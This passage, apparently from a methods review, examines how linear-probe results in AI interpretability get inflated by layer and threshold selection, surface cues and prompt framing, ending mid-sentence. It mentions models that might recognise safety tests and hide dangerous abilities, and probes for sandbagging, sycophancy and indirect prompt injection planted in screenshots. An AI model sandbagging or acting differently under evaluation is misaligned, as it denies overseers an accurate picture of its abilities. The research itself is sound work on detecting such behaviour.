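In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) measured how much choosing the layer on test data raises the test score. They probed six models trained on large collections of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity. They probed each model on three datasets, with its trained weights and again with random weights, for a total of 36 cases. In each case, they took the highest test score at any layer and subtracted the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data. The difference averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191.

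This difference can never be negative, and it includes more than luck on the test set, because the validation data may also favor a layer that really is worse. This is especially likely if the validation and test data come from different people. One of the three datasets has 159 test recordings from only four people. The 0.034 is therefore better read as the total drop in score from choosing the layer on validation data instead of test data than as the inflation alone.

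Choosing the layer on validation data also changed conclusions. Researchers often report that a middle layer predicts a property better than a network's output layer. In 9 of the 36 cases, the middle layer was ahead when Jeon and colleagues chose it on test data but clearly behind when they chose it on validation data. In one of these, it went from 0.006 ahead to 0.139 behind. The middle layer had a real advantage in 11 cases, the largest being 0.202.

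A validation set can be too small to show which layer is best. When Jeon and colleagues compared the trained and random versions of one model, the trained version was ahead by 0.011 in one run and by 0.104 in another. The gap changed because several layers had nearly equal validation scores and each run picked a different one. Jeon and colleagues recommend publishing the scores for all layers so that readers can see whether the result depends on a peak at a single layer.

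Choosing a separate layer for every test set can also make a probe seem to transfer better than it does. The medical probes in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* were trained on exam questions in textbook style and tested on the same kind of question written in the style of a patient, a hurried clinician or an internet user. When the researchers picked the best layer for each style on its own test set, AUROC was on average 0.095 lower in the new styles than in textbook style. When they picked the layer using only textbook questions, as someone without labels in the new styles would have to, the average drop was 0.160. The 0.160 figure is probably somewhat too high, because choosing the layer that did best on textbook questions inflates the textbook score but not the others.

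The choice of prompt can matter even more than the choice of layer. Brzezinka asked "Who is…?" about people and "What is…?" about cities, and probes trained on cities and tested on people scored as low as 0.637. When he then used the same neutral question, "What do you know about…?", for cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored 0.999 or higher on cities in all four models, although those trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers. He had a reason for changing the prompt and reports both results. A researcher who tried several prompts and reported only the best result could have gained far more than 0.034.

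### When arbitrary directions score high too

Yen's probes for conflicts between a passage and a model's memory show the widest gap between a layer chosen without the test data and the layer that does best on it. On held-out data from the probes' training task, layer 20 was more accurate than the last layer (88% against 82%). On the new task of telling restored years from copied ones, the AUROC was 0.63 at layer 20 and 0.98 at the last layer. A researcher who chose between these two layers by held-out accuracy would have reported the 0.63.

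Luck in choosing the layer doesn't explain the score of 0.98. Yen ran a permutation test that kept the highest score across 21 layers for each shuffle, and none of the 2,000 shuffles matched the real result. But random directions can also score above 0.9 on these claims, as noted in the previous section.

A score that beats the shuffled labels shows only that the two groups of claims differ along the probe's direction, because shuffling removes every difference between the groups. These groups differ so much that probes trained directly on them scored at least 0.98 at every layer, and many arbitrary directions also separate them. To attribute the score to a conflict signal, Yen had to show that the conflict probe does better than an arbitrary direction.

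He compared the probe with 2,000 random directions at each layer and corrected for the number of layers with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 21, the next by 20 and so on. At layer 18, in a comparison between conflicting and ordinary claims, the correction raised the p-value from 0.046 to 0.93. Only the last layer remained significant, with corrected values of 0.02 and 0.03 on the two comparisons. These rose to 0.15 and 0.19 when he drew the random directions to match how activations vary among the claims. The probe fell clearly short of the standard he had set before running the comparison, which was to beat random directions at half of the layers or more.

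### The threshold with the best result

To turn scores into decisions, researchers often pick the threshold that maximises Youden's J:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

J is 0 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. On the ROC plot, it is the height of the curve above the diagonal. For the ten invented scores at the beginning, a threshold of 4.5 gives J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When half of the cases are positive, accuracy is (1 + J)/2, so maximising J also maximises accuracy.

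Choosing this threshold on the test set makes the result too high, for the same reason that choosing the best layer does. A useless probe tested on 42 examples per class has an average J of 0.13 at its best threshold, so it seems to be right 56% of the time. A score obtained this way is an upper limit, because the threshold will usually do worse on new examples.

In 2008, medical researchers used simulations to measure the bias from choosing a threshold on the same data used to evaluate it. They generated normally distributed test results for sick and healthy people, with means two standard deviations apart, so the best possible threshold had a true positive rate and a true negative rate of 84% each. In samples of 40 people, half of them sick, they picked the threshold with the highest J (the sum of the two rates minus one). The median estimate of both rates was 90%, which gives a J of 0.80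 instead of 0.68. In samples of 200, the median was 86%, but 27% of the samples still overstated the rates by more than five percentage points.

The bias depends on the number of cases in each class. When 10% of people were sick, the simulated true positive rate was too high by 5.9 percentage points and the true negative rate by 3.6. The same researchers found in five reviews of real medical tests that studies that picked the threshold on their own data reported better accuracy than studies that didn't. The difference was roughly equivalent to 87% versus 84% on both rates.

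A more recent study with real patients found a larger bias in samples of similar size. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew many samples from a large database and compared each sample's best cutoff with the 8-point cutoff from the full data. The best cutoffs overstated the true positive rate by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100, 4.9 in samples of 200, 2.2 in samples of 500 and 1.8 in samples of 1,000. The true negative rate was off by less than one percentage point at every sample size. This pattern is expected if people with depression were a minority in each sample, and it should also appear in probe studies with few positives.

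The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on separate data. When there are too few examples to set some aside, a researcher can leave out one case, choose the threshold on the rest, classify the omitted case, and repeat for every case. In the 2008 simulations with 40 people, this method brought the true positive rate to within four points of the correct value, but it sometimes made the true negative rate as much as five points too low. The researchers advised having at least 100 people with the disease and 100 without before choosing a threshold from the data.

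### A ranking that transfers and a threshold that does not

A threshold chosen on separate data can still fail when the inputs change. The medical probes are a clear example. The version for Llama-3-8B kept much of its ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones when the writing style changed, but the threshold with the highest J moved across almost the whole range from 0 to 1:

| Writing style | AUROC | Best threshold on the test set | Accuracy at that threshold | Accuracy at 0.5 |
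|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 0.64 | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 0.97 | 67.5% | 64.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 1.00 | 65.0% | 59.5% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 0.04 | 68.0% | 63.0% |

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* treats the accuracy at the best threshold as an optimistic upper bound. Some of the movement in the threshold is noise, because each style has only 200 test examples and J can be nearly the same over a wide range of thresholds.

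Noise can't explain everything, though. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probe for Gemma-3-4B labelled only about 15 of 200 clinical-note answers as correct, although half of the 200 were. Its scores had shifted downwards as a group, which doesn't change AUROC.

The probe's predicted probabilities also differed from the actual share of correct answers, by 0.34 on average across the four models and four styles. Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts raw scores to probabilities, reduced this difference to 0.135. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't improve the ranking, and its curve depends on the data used to fit it. An operator who wants to use such a probe on clinical notes therefore needs some labelled clinical notes to set the threshold and others to measure how well the probe works.

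## What else could produce the same score?

A researcher can fix the sign, layer and threshold in advance, test on plenty of examples and still attribute the score to the wrong property. Each example's label only records which of two sets it came from, so any difference between the sets can produce the score. Similarly, a medical test can look good when a study compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers.

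### A banner full of nonsense

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied AI agents that use websites by looking at screenshots. An attacker can plant instructions for such an agent on a page, which is called indirect prompt injection. Li and colleagues replayed 80 recorded tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and pasted a banner with malicious instructions onto one screenshot in each. A linear probe separated the steps with a banner from ordinary steps with an AUROC of 0.998.

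This looks like evidence that the model recognises attacks. But the label only marks the presence of injected material, as *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack*, evidently an account of the same experiment, points out. Li and colleagues therefore kept the probe fixed and changed what the banner said, leaving its position, font and colour alone:

| Content of the banner | AUROC against ordinary steps | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
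|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responds mainly to a banner with writing on it, whether or not the writing means anything. It may still be slightly sensitive to meaning. The test set has only 20 tasks, so the interval around 0.489 is wide, from 0.33 to 0.65, and the probe tended to score malicious instructions above harmless ones. But Li and colleagues used only five harmless instructions, so the difference could come from how those five were worded.

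The control in the original plan would have missed all this, because its harmless banner differed from the malicious one in colour, length and style as well as meaning. The probe separated that banner from ordinary steps with an AUROC of only 0.537, which seemed to show that it ignored harmless banners. Such a control is informative only if it matches the positives in everything except the property being tested.

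Li and colleagues also hid attacks in text that the agent reads, either in the page's code or in the output of a tool. The probes reached only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier given four numbers and no activations scored 1.000 on both. The numbers were the position of the step, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than the clean version of the same step. The last is zero for every clean step and positive for every attacked one, so the perfect score follows from how the dataset was built. A detector can therefore pass this test without using the content of any instructions. This doesn't show that the probes used length, and their lower scores mean that any use they made of it was imperfect. A more telling test compared malicious insertions with harmless ones of roughly the same length. The probes gave the harmless text the higher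 attack score more often than not, with AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

### Random labels for every word

An older check tests whether the probe has learned the task by itself, with little contribution from the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) examined probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These tags follow no linguistic rule, so a probe can only learn them by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

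A linear probe predicted 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones correctly, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify each word.

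*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks hardly resemble language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorise each word's tag.

A more serious limit is that selectivity can't identify what the probe has found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, says high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property. The banner experiment is a counterexample. When Li and colleagues trained their probe on shuffled labels, it fitted the training data perfectly but scored 0.492 on the real test labels. The original probe's score of 0.998 therefore didn't come from memorisation, but it still didn't measure malice. As with Yen's conflict probes, scoring higher than a probe trained on shuffled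 labels shows only that the two sets differ.

A control can rule out an alternative explanation if it preserves what that explanation relies on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control on probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 probes at the layers it focuses on beat this control, so position alone can't explain their scores. Their AUROCs were higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

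### Untrained networks and the input layer

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because they deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons, they found "brain activity" that seemed to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports an equivalent result for BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe still predicted better than chance whether the reviews were positive.

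A network with random weights still produces different activations for different words, and a probe can learn which of them go with good reviews. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends comparing a probe's score with its score on a randomised network, not with guessing. For example, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in single entries of the activation, reports average scores of 0.763 to 0.844 for three trained models and 0.603 to 0.679 for the same models with random weights. The random-weight models therefore had between about a third and a half of the trained models' advantage over guessing, which would score 0.5.

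If a probe does much better on the trained network than on an untrained one, training made the property easier to read. But training also makes topic, tone and layout easier to read, so the comparison can't show whether the probe uses the property itself or one of these.

A related check is to train a probe at layer 0, on the vectors that represent the input tokens before the model has processed them. *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (Leung, 2026) does this for Gemma 3 1B, using short template sentences that contain positive or negative adjectives. The probe reached 100% accuracy at layer 0, even though none of the test adjectives appeared in the training sentences. "Glorious" and "wonderful" have similar input vectors, so the probe could classify new adjectives without anything the model computes later.

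Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the "not" predicts the label on its own. The probe's accuracy fell to exactly 50% at layer 0, but rose over the next layers to 100% by layer 8. Here the probe depends on information the model builds by combining words.

The shuffled-label control would not have separated the two cases, since selectivity was high in both. Selectivity for the plain adjectives peaked at 0.73. Accuracy at that layer was 1.00, so the control probe must have been right only 27% of the time. That is well below chance, so part of the peak comes from random variation in the control.

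Layer 0 is a useful check only if the probe's input there includes the relevant words. Leung averaged over all tokens, but a probe on the last token receives only that token's vector. If every prompt ends with the same words, the probe will be at chance at layer 0, however obvious the differences earlier in the prompt are. Its accuracy will then rise with depth as later layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt, including its format.

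### Classifiers that see only the text

A surface baseline is a classifier whose input is the text, or a few simple facts about it, without any of the model's activations. The usual choice is logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words and short phrases that give more weight to rarer ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats both such a classifier and always guessing the more common label.

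Many probes score only slightly better than classifiers that use word counts alone. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97 from word counts, and its sycophancy probes improved on these by only 0.01 to 0.08. The evaluation awareness test set that Noël examined is also largely separable by surface form. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes for harmful prompts were more than 98% accurate, while word-count classifiers ranged from 84% to 100% and mostly exceeded 95%.

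Some probes do clearly outperform text baselines. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested whether the activations of safety classifiers can be used to detect the classifiers' mistakes. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, a probe caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A text baseline trained for the same purpose caught 7% to 56%, and trailed the probe by at least 21 percentage points in every combination.

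A model may represent a property even when a baseline matches the probe's score. Suppose that every false statement in a dataset mentions the moon and no true one does. A word counter will score 1.0, and so will a probe, whether or not the model represents which statements are true.

Beating a TF-IDF baseline is also limited evidence. The model computes its activations from the text, so some function of the text always predicts whatever the probe predicts. Beating TF-IDF rules out explanations based on word counts, but not ones based on word order or sentence structure.

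### Changing the text

Wang and colleagues also tested directly whether the probes depended on surface patterns. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt and keep the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. These results show that the probes do respond to phrasing, whereas the baseline showed only that phrasing would have been enough to produce the score.

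*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias after removing text that gives the behaviour away, such as system prompts that ask for it and written reasoning that reveals it. This filtering lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 in the unfiltered tests.

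The sandbagging probe's score fell from 0.89 to 0.51, about chance, when nothing in the text revealed the behaviour. Some of that drop may have come from training the models, which changed their weights as well as their output. But anyone trying to detect a model that sandbags without being told to should expect a score closer to 0.51 than to 0.89.

Removing words can also reverse a probe's ranking. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the most predictive words were removed. A probe that had only lost its evidence would have fallen to 0.5, so something else in the text still pushes the scores in the wrong direction.

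### Subtracting the format

Researchers can also subtract surface features from the activations instead of changing the text. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used this method to question the claim that language models have separate internal modes for different kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B questions from three benchmarks, one each for deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation), with 250 questions from each. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

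The three kinds of reasoning came from three different datasets, so a probe that distinguishes the datasets gets the same score. To separate format from reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from the dataset it came from, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted the prediction. Accuracy on what remained was about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for chance. They concluded that the probe had detected only format.

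The subtraction can't support that conclusion. Each dataset corresponds to exactly one kind of reasoning, so predicting activations from the dataset and subtracting the result removes nearly all of the difference between the three class means. If all classes have the same mean, logistic regression fits the training data best with every weight at zero, so it guesses. This would happen even in a model with three perfectly distinct modes of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuine signal, and leave to later work a version that subtracts only option count and length. When they restricted the test to the two benchmarks with four answer options, the probe still scored nearly perfectly, so option count doesn't fully explain the score.

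The experiment shows that perfect accuracy was not evidence of separate reasoning modes, because dataset and reasoning type were confounded from the start. It can't show that the modes don't exist, which would require testing different kinds of reasoning within a single dataset and format. The layer-0 check would not have revealed the confound. Accuracy rose with depth from near chance, as in Leung's negation experiment, but it started low because the probe read only the last token and all the prompts ended with the same words.

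### A compliance detector that ignores the rule

Subtraction is more informative when the surface features only partly coincide with the label. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited their own probe in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*. It is meant to detect whether a described situation breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. The probe, a difference of means on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had an average AUROC of 0.952 across 20 areas of regulation and company policy.

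Sadhu and colleagues compared this with several alternatives:

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Compliance probe | 0.952 |
| Sentiment direction learned from film reviews | 0.914 |
| Word counts | 0.896 |
| Random directions, with the same choice of layer | 0.714 |

The selection floor here, 0.714, is an average over random directions. It is high because random directions do separate the texts at the chosen layer. It doesn't come from luck on the test set, because the layer was chosen on separate data. On film reviews, the floor was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs.

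The sentiment direction came closest to matching the probe, even though it was derived without any compliance cases. Descriptions of violations evidently sound negative. Before the experiment, Sadhu and colleagues had decided that the probe should clearly beat the best simple baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, and it did so in 11. The criterion was somewhat harsh, since picking the best of several baselines in each area favours the baselines for the same reason that picking the best layer favours a probe.

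They then subtracted the part of the scores that word content, sentiment, length and entropy could predict. The AUROC fell to 0.771, compared with a new floor of 0.587, and exceeded the floor in 18 of the 20 areas. So the activations carry some signal that these features don't capture, even on a dataset where word counts do very well. The remaining signal could still reflect a surface feature that nobody measured. It could also understate what the model represents, because readers recognise a violation partly by the words that describe it, so subtracting those words removes some of the concept too.

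To test whether the signal amounts to compliance, Sadhu and colleagues changed the rule. Deleting it or replacing it with one from a different area left the AUROC at 0.955. With the rule alone and no scenario, the AUROC was 0.563, so the probe detects situations that sound like violations, whatever the rule permits.

To rule out shortcuts, they also built 200 sets of four cases, each combining two rules with two scenarios. In one set, the first rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant retail accounts below $1,000 and institutional ones below $5,000, and the second rule swaps the limits. One scenario describes a $2,500 retail account and the other a $2,500 institutional account. Every rule and every scenario appears once with each label, so word counts score exactly 0.500. The original probe scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models, and the best of several probes trained on these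 cases reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of them, so the task is solvable. Because word counts do no better than chance here, the probe's failure does count against the claim that it compares the situation with the rule.

### When a text classifier is a fair rival

Researchers usually train surface baselines on labelled examples from the same dataset they use to test the probe. This is fair if the probe was trained on the same examples, but not if its direction came from other data or from a method without labels, because then only the baseline can learn the quirks of the target dataset. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) compares a word-count classifier trained on target labels with probes transferred without any target labels, and attributes the gap between them to the number of labels each received.

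A text classifier trained on the target labels still shows whether the dataset contains shortcuts. But a direction fixed beforehand couldn't have learned shortcuts specific to that dataset, so scoring below the classifier doesn't mean the direction relies on them. To compare the two as detectors, a researcher should train both on the same outside data and test both on the target dataset.

Sadhu and colleagues compared a probe direction with word counts on eleven datasets about compliance and safety, training on ten and testing on the one left out. On the compliance cases, word counts scored 0.896 with target labels but 0.523 without them, which is close to chance. The probe direction still scored 0.783, compared with 0.538 for random directions, so it didn't learn what it detects from the vocabulary of those cases. Over all eleven datasets, though, both methods averaged 0.728. On legal questions,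 word counts scored 0.865, while the probe direction scored 0.549, no better than a random direction.

A shortcut can exist in a benchmark's test set but not in its training set. On DynaBench, another compliance benchmark, a word-count classifier trained and tested on different parts of the test set reached an AUROC of 0.982 and an F1 score (which combines precision and the true positive rate) of 0.88. When it was trained on the benchmark's training set instead, its F1 score was 0.51 to 0.61, close to chance. A detector trained on that set could hardly have learned the shortcut, so the shortcut can't explain the detector's score.

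## Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves in it as it would with real users. A model that recognised the test could hide dangerous abilities, and the problem would get worse over time if larger models recognised tests more reliably. Two studies tested this by comparing probe scores across model sizes. They built their probes the same way and used the same 400 test prompts, but found opposite trends.

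### 480 probes on one model

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed the recipe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. One of their training sets has 203 questions asking the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, with the options "Yes" and "No". They recorded the activations at each answer and used the difference between the two means as the probe direction. To score a new prompt, they projected each token's activation onto this direction and averaged the results.

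Nguyen and colleagues tested 480 probes, one for each combination of six training sets and 80 layers, on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. Half the prompts were test questions and half were user requests. The best layer was kept for each training set, and the six selected probes had AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.829. These scores were not checked on held-out data, although luck in choosing the layer adds little with 200 prompts per class. A more serious problem is that the top-scoring probe was trained on 280 prompts from the same dataset. The second-best probe, trained on the 203 questions, scored 0.816, and later studies copied it.

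Nguyen and colleagues compared this second probe with prompt length (0.584), the number of special characters (0.598) and random directions at the same layer (0.517), and concluded that the probe had learned meaningful features. These controls are weak. Without folding, random directions average 0.5 even if each one separates the prompts well. Length and special characters don't account for the words in the prompts, which are the most obvious surface feature.

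### A rising trend in 15 models

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the 203-question probe to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by the distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at its best layer. This score treats an AUROC below 0.5 the same as one equally far above it, and the best layer is chosen on the test set. They reported that the score rises with model size as a power law, which would make it possible to forecast the evaluation awareness of future models.

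The score can't exceed 0.5, so it can't follow a rising power law indefinitely. Its correlation with model size is 0.600, with a 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.85 for 15 independent models. This suggests that the score rises with size, but doesn't establish the shape of the rise. Models from one family share much of their training, so they provide less information than independent models would.

Another family, Qwen 2.5, didn't fit the trend because its smaller models scored unusually high. Chaudhary and colleagues moved the whole family to an appendix, citing reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark material in training. They disclosed this, but leaving out a family that breaks the trend selects models by their results, much as reporting the best layer's score selects layers. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B's score changed substantially with the prompt template, and they kept the developer's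 default, which gave the highest score.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, later published AUROCs for every layer of six models, using a slightly different token position. Their results show how much folding can contribute to a trend. The highest AUROC was 0.70 in Phi-3-Mini and 0.73 in the larger Phi-3-Medium. But some layers of Phi-3-Medium ranked the prompts in reverse, with AUROCs as low as 0.22, so its folded score is 0.28. Phi-3-Mini's folded score is 0.20, so folding increases the gain from 0.03 to 0.08.

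### A falling trend in 11 models

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the measurement with more sizes per family and included Qwen 2.5. A depth of 0 in this table means the start of the network and 1 the end:

| Model | Best-layer AUROC | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
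| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

As model size increases, the score rises and falls within Qwen 2.5, while in Gemma 2 it falls with each increase in size. Across all 11 models, its correlation with the logarithm of size is about −0.55, almost as strong as the earlier 0.600 but in the opposite direction. Some of the changes between sizes are too large to be sampling error. For example, the drop from 0.792 to 0.690 between the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen is about three standard errors.

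Manek also tested whether the models had memorised the benchmark. No model came close to reproducing the rest of a prompt from its first 60%, and every model predicted the benchmark prompts less well than related ones. Simple memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain Qwen's scores, but these tests can't rule out that the models were trained on a lot of text about AI evaluation in general.

In the last column, the best layer for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 is late in most of the smaller models and early in the largest ones. Manek also concluded from this that large models might register the difference between tests and real use sooner.

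### The same task in 36 framings

Noël suspected that the disagreement came from the prompts used to build the probe direction. These prompts must contrast evaluation with ordinary use, but thousands of wordings would do that, and each research team picks one. To measure the effect of this choice, Noël wrote six short paragraphs that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text was identical throughout. Noël used each pair to build a probe direction for each of four Qwen 2.5 models, and followed the published studies in scoring them.

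Three of the pairs share an evaluation framing, in which an oversight team monitors the session, and differ only in the description of ordinary use:

| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model behind a production app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
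| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they chose the first description, and that it shrinks if they chose the third. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Both published correlations fall inside this range.

With only four models, such a range proves little by itself. Four unrelated pairs of numbers are equally likely to give any correlation between −1 and 1, so 36 random results would probably cover almost the same range. Noël therefore split the 400 test prompts into random halves and calculated each framing pair's slope on both. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, equivalent to 0.874 for the full set of prompts. So sampling error in the test prompts doesn't explain the slopes, and the four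 models do score in a different order under different framings.

This also weakens the case for leaving Qwen out. The small Qwen models outscored the larger ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs, whereas they should score high under any framing if the reason is that they had seen the benchmark.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

Noël summarised these results with generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests whose results depend on how they are given. For example, a student's exam mark depends on the student, which questions came up and who marked the answers. Researchers using the theory take scores from many combinations of students, questions and markers, and estimate how much of the variance comes from each and from their interactions.

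Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose model A scores 0.20 under one framing and 0.10 under a second, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. The two models have the same average, and so do the two framings, so all of the variance comes from the interaction. Establishing which model is more aware of being tested would require more framings, because more prompts would only measure these four scores more precisely.

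The published scores have this problem. In Noël's main experiment, just 0.8% of the variance belonged to the model. A reliability coefficient expresses what this means for comparing models:

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × framing)/k + V(model × prompt)/n + V(rest)/(k·n)]

V is a variance component, k is the number of framing pairs, and n is the number of blocks of test prompts. A reliability of 1 means the differences between models would be the same with new framings and new prompts, and 0 means they would not recur at all. With one framing pair, as in the published studies, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test prompts would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541, which is still below the usual standard of 0.80 for comparing individuals.

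Reliability stays low even with many framings because the four models' scores hardly differ when averaged across framings. These averages span 0.023, whereas the same models' scores span 0.102 in Manek's table. If the true differences were as large as those in Manek's table, about nine framing pairs would give a reliability of 0.80.

The probe directions confirm that the wording matters more than the examples. Two directions built from the same framing pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different framing pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.375, an angle of about 68°.

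Choices that published descriptions of methods leave out also had a large effect. Noël wrote 12 versions of the code that all fit the published description but differed in details such as whether the average included tokens that contain only spaces. Differences among these versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, a difference in how the prompt file marked line endings reversed the sign of a main result.

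### Directions without content

The 400 test prompts are also a problem because the evaluation questions are mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the real requests ask for things like messages and lectures. A classifier using only word counts separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. It was trained on labels from this test set, so comparing it directly with the probes isn't fair, but its score shows how well wording alone distinguishes the two kinds of prompt.

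To measure how well directions without any relevant content separate these prompts, Noël rebuilt Manek's probes for four Qwen 2.5 models 200 times, swapping the answers in about half of the question pairs, chosen at random. Manek's code contains two ways of formatting the prompts, with no record of which produced the published results, so Noël tried both. The average score of these directions ranged from 70% to 116% of the published score across the eight combinations of model and format.

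For the 7B model, the content-free averages under the two formats, 0.220 and 0.203, are both higher than the published score of 0.190. The 0.5B model's published score of 0.211 looks like a real signal under one format, where the content-free average is 0.148, but not under the other, where it is 0.206. No model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the content-free average under both formats.

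### What survived the reanalysis

Noël could apply only one correction to the scores of Chaudhary and colleagues' 15 models, which was to subtract each model's selection floor. The scores still rose with model size afterward. The floor was typically 30% of the reported score, but it hardly depended on model size, so removing it lowered the correlation between size and score only from 0.600 to 0.561.

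That correction accounts only for luck in choosing the layer. Comparing the scores with content-free directions would have required running all 15 models, including one with 70 billion parameters. It is also unknown what trend these models would show under other framings. Two of the score files released with the two studies have layers and prompts swapped relative to the other files, and the sign of the published trend depends on which arrangement is right. Noël asked both teams about this discrepancy, which remains unresolved.

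Manek's finding about the depth of the best layer did not hold up. Several layers in a model often have almost the same AUROC, so a small change in the test prompts can move the best layer a long way. When Noël resampled the prompts, the best layer moved across 26% of the network's depth in the median case and 83% in the worst. The depth may still shift with model size, but the best layer's position is too unstable to show whether it does.

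The best layer for a probe can differ sharply between studies of the same model. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of probe as Manek on part of the same test set. Its best layers for the two Llama 3.2 models closely match Manek's. But for Gemma 2 9B, it found the peak at layer 4 of 41, while Manek found it almost at the end of the network.

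Noël's own numbers have limits too. The 0.8% comes from four models in one family, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, so a trend that emerges over a wider range of sizes could have gone unnoticed. Noël repeated the experiment on two more families:

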